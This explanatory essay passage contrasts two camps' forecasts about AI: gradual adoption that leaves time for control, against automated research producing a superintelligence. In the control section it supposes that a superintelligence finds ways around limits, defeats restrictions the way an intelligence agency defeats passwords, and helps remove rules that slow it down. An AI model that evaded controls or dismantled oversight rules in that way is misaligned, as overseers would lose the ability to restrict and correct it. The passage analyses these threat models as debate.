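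A new technology may also change the conditions under which the old explanation worked. Trott recounts Steel's example of a Malaysian village where an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers were better off at first. Then landowners hired fewer labourers, because machines could harvest quickly enough for the second planting. With less need for workers, landowners also gave up customs that had helped poorer villagers, such as feasts and lower rents after bad harvests. An accurate account of the village before the project would have misled anyone who used it to predict the village's future. Widespread use of AI could similarly change the companies, governments and skills that have kept other technologies safe.

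### Why the two camps disagree as packages

Narayanan and Kapoor have read much of the same evidence as the AI Futures Project but expect a very different future. Each side's views on speed, capability and control support one another.

| Issue | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Real-world trials, rules and habits keep AI's effects gradual | AI companies use their own systems at once to speed up research |
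| Capability | Limits outside AI systems remain even if the systems improve their own design | Automated research leads to superintelligence, which finds ways around the limits |
| Control | Gradual adoption leaves time to test, monitor and restrict systems | Restrictions fail against a superintelligence, so its goals must be safe |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system which misunderstands instructions would fail in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one. This is reassuring if organisations adopt AI gradually and it doesn't become much more capable between one job and the next. But if an AI company automates its research and soon has a far more capable system, the earlier system's success in minor jobs is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

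The AI Futures Project accepts that control is useful while AI is near human level, but compares controlling a superintelligence to defending yourself against a national intelligence agency. A good password is enough against most criminals, but not against an agency determined to get your data. Even spy agencies don't rely on computer security alone; they also try to make sure their staff are loyal. The comparison works only if AI becomes that capable, which depends on whether the group is right about automated research. The group also expects a superintelligence to help its developers influence bureaucracies and remove rules that slow it down, so the group's view of capability in turn supports its view of speed.

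These connections explain why there is so little middle ground. Suppose we give a 50 percent probability to each of three claims: that AI's effects will be slow, that its power will stay limited, and that people can control it. If the claims are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that some are true and others false. Now suppose the second and third claims each have a 90 percent chance of being true if the first is true, and of being false if it is false. There is then about a 40 percent chance that all three are true, about a 40 percent chance that all three are false, and only a 19 percent chance of a mixed outcome. Someone can therefore be unsure which of the two futures to expect and still think a mixture is unlikely.

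Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who mix parts of the two views may contradict themselves. They add that if their own view is mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

Evidence that seems important to one camp can therefore fail to change the other's view. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured AI progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their group's scenario, and later revised this to about 75 percent. That matters a great deal for when automated research might arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their theory, because it doesn't depend on how fast capabilities improve. Slow adoption in hospitals likewise does little to reassure the AI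 Futures Project.

The packages are somewhat flexible. Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as separable, and both camps support many of the same policies. The camps' joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Its coauthors agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI systems shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. They disagree about whether control can still work once AI greatly exceeds human abilities.

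People can also hold intermediate probabilities. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

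The most useful new evidence would be about how the claims within each package are linked. If faster research inside AI companies soon produced systems that got past the usual delays in medicine, law and manufacturing, that would seriously weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's views on both speed and capability. If research kept accelerating for years while those delays remained, the AI Futures Project would have less reason to expect greater capability to overcome every other limit.
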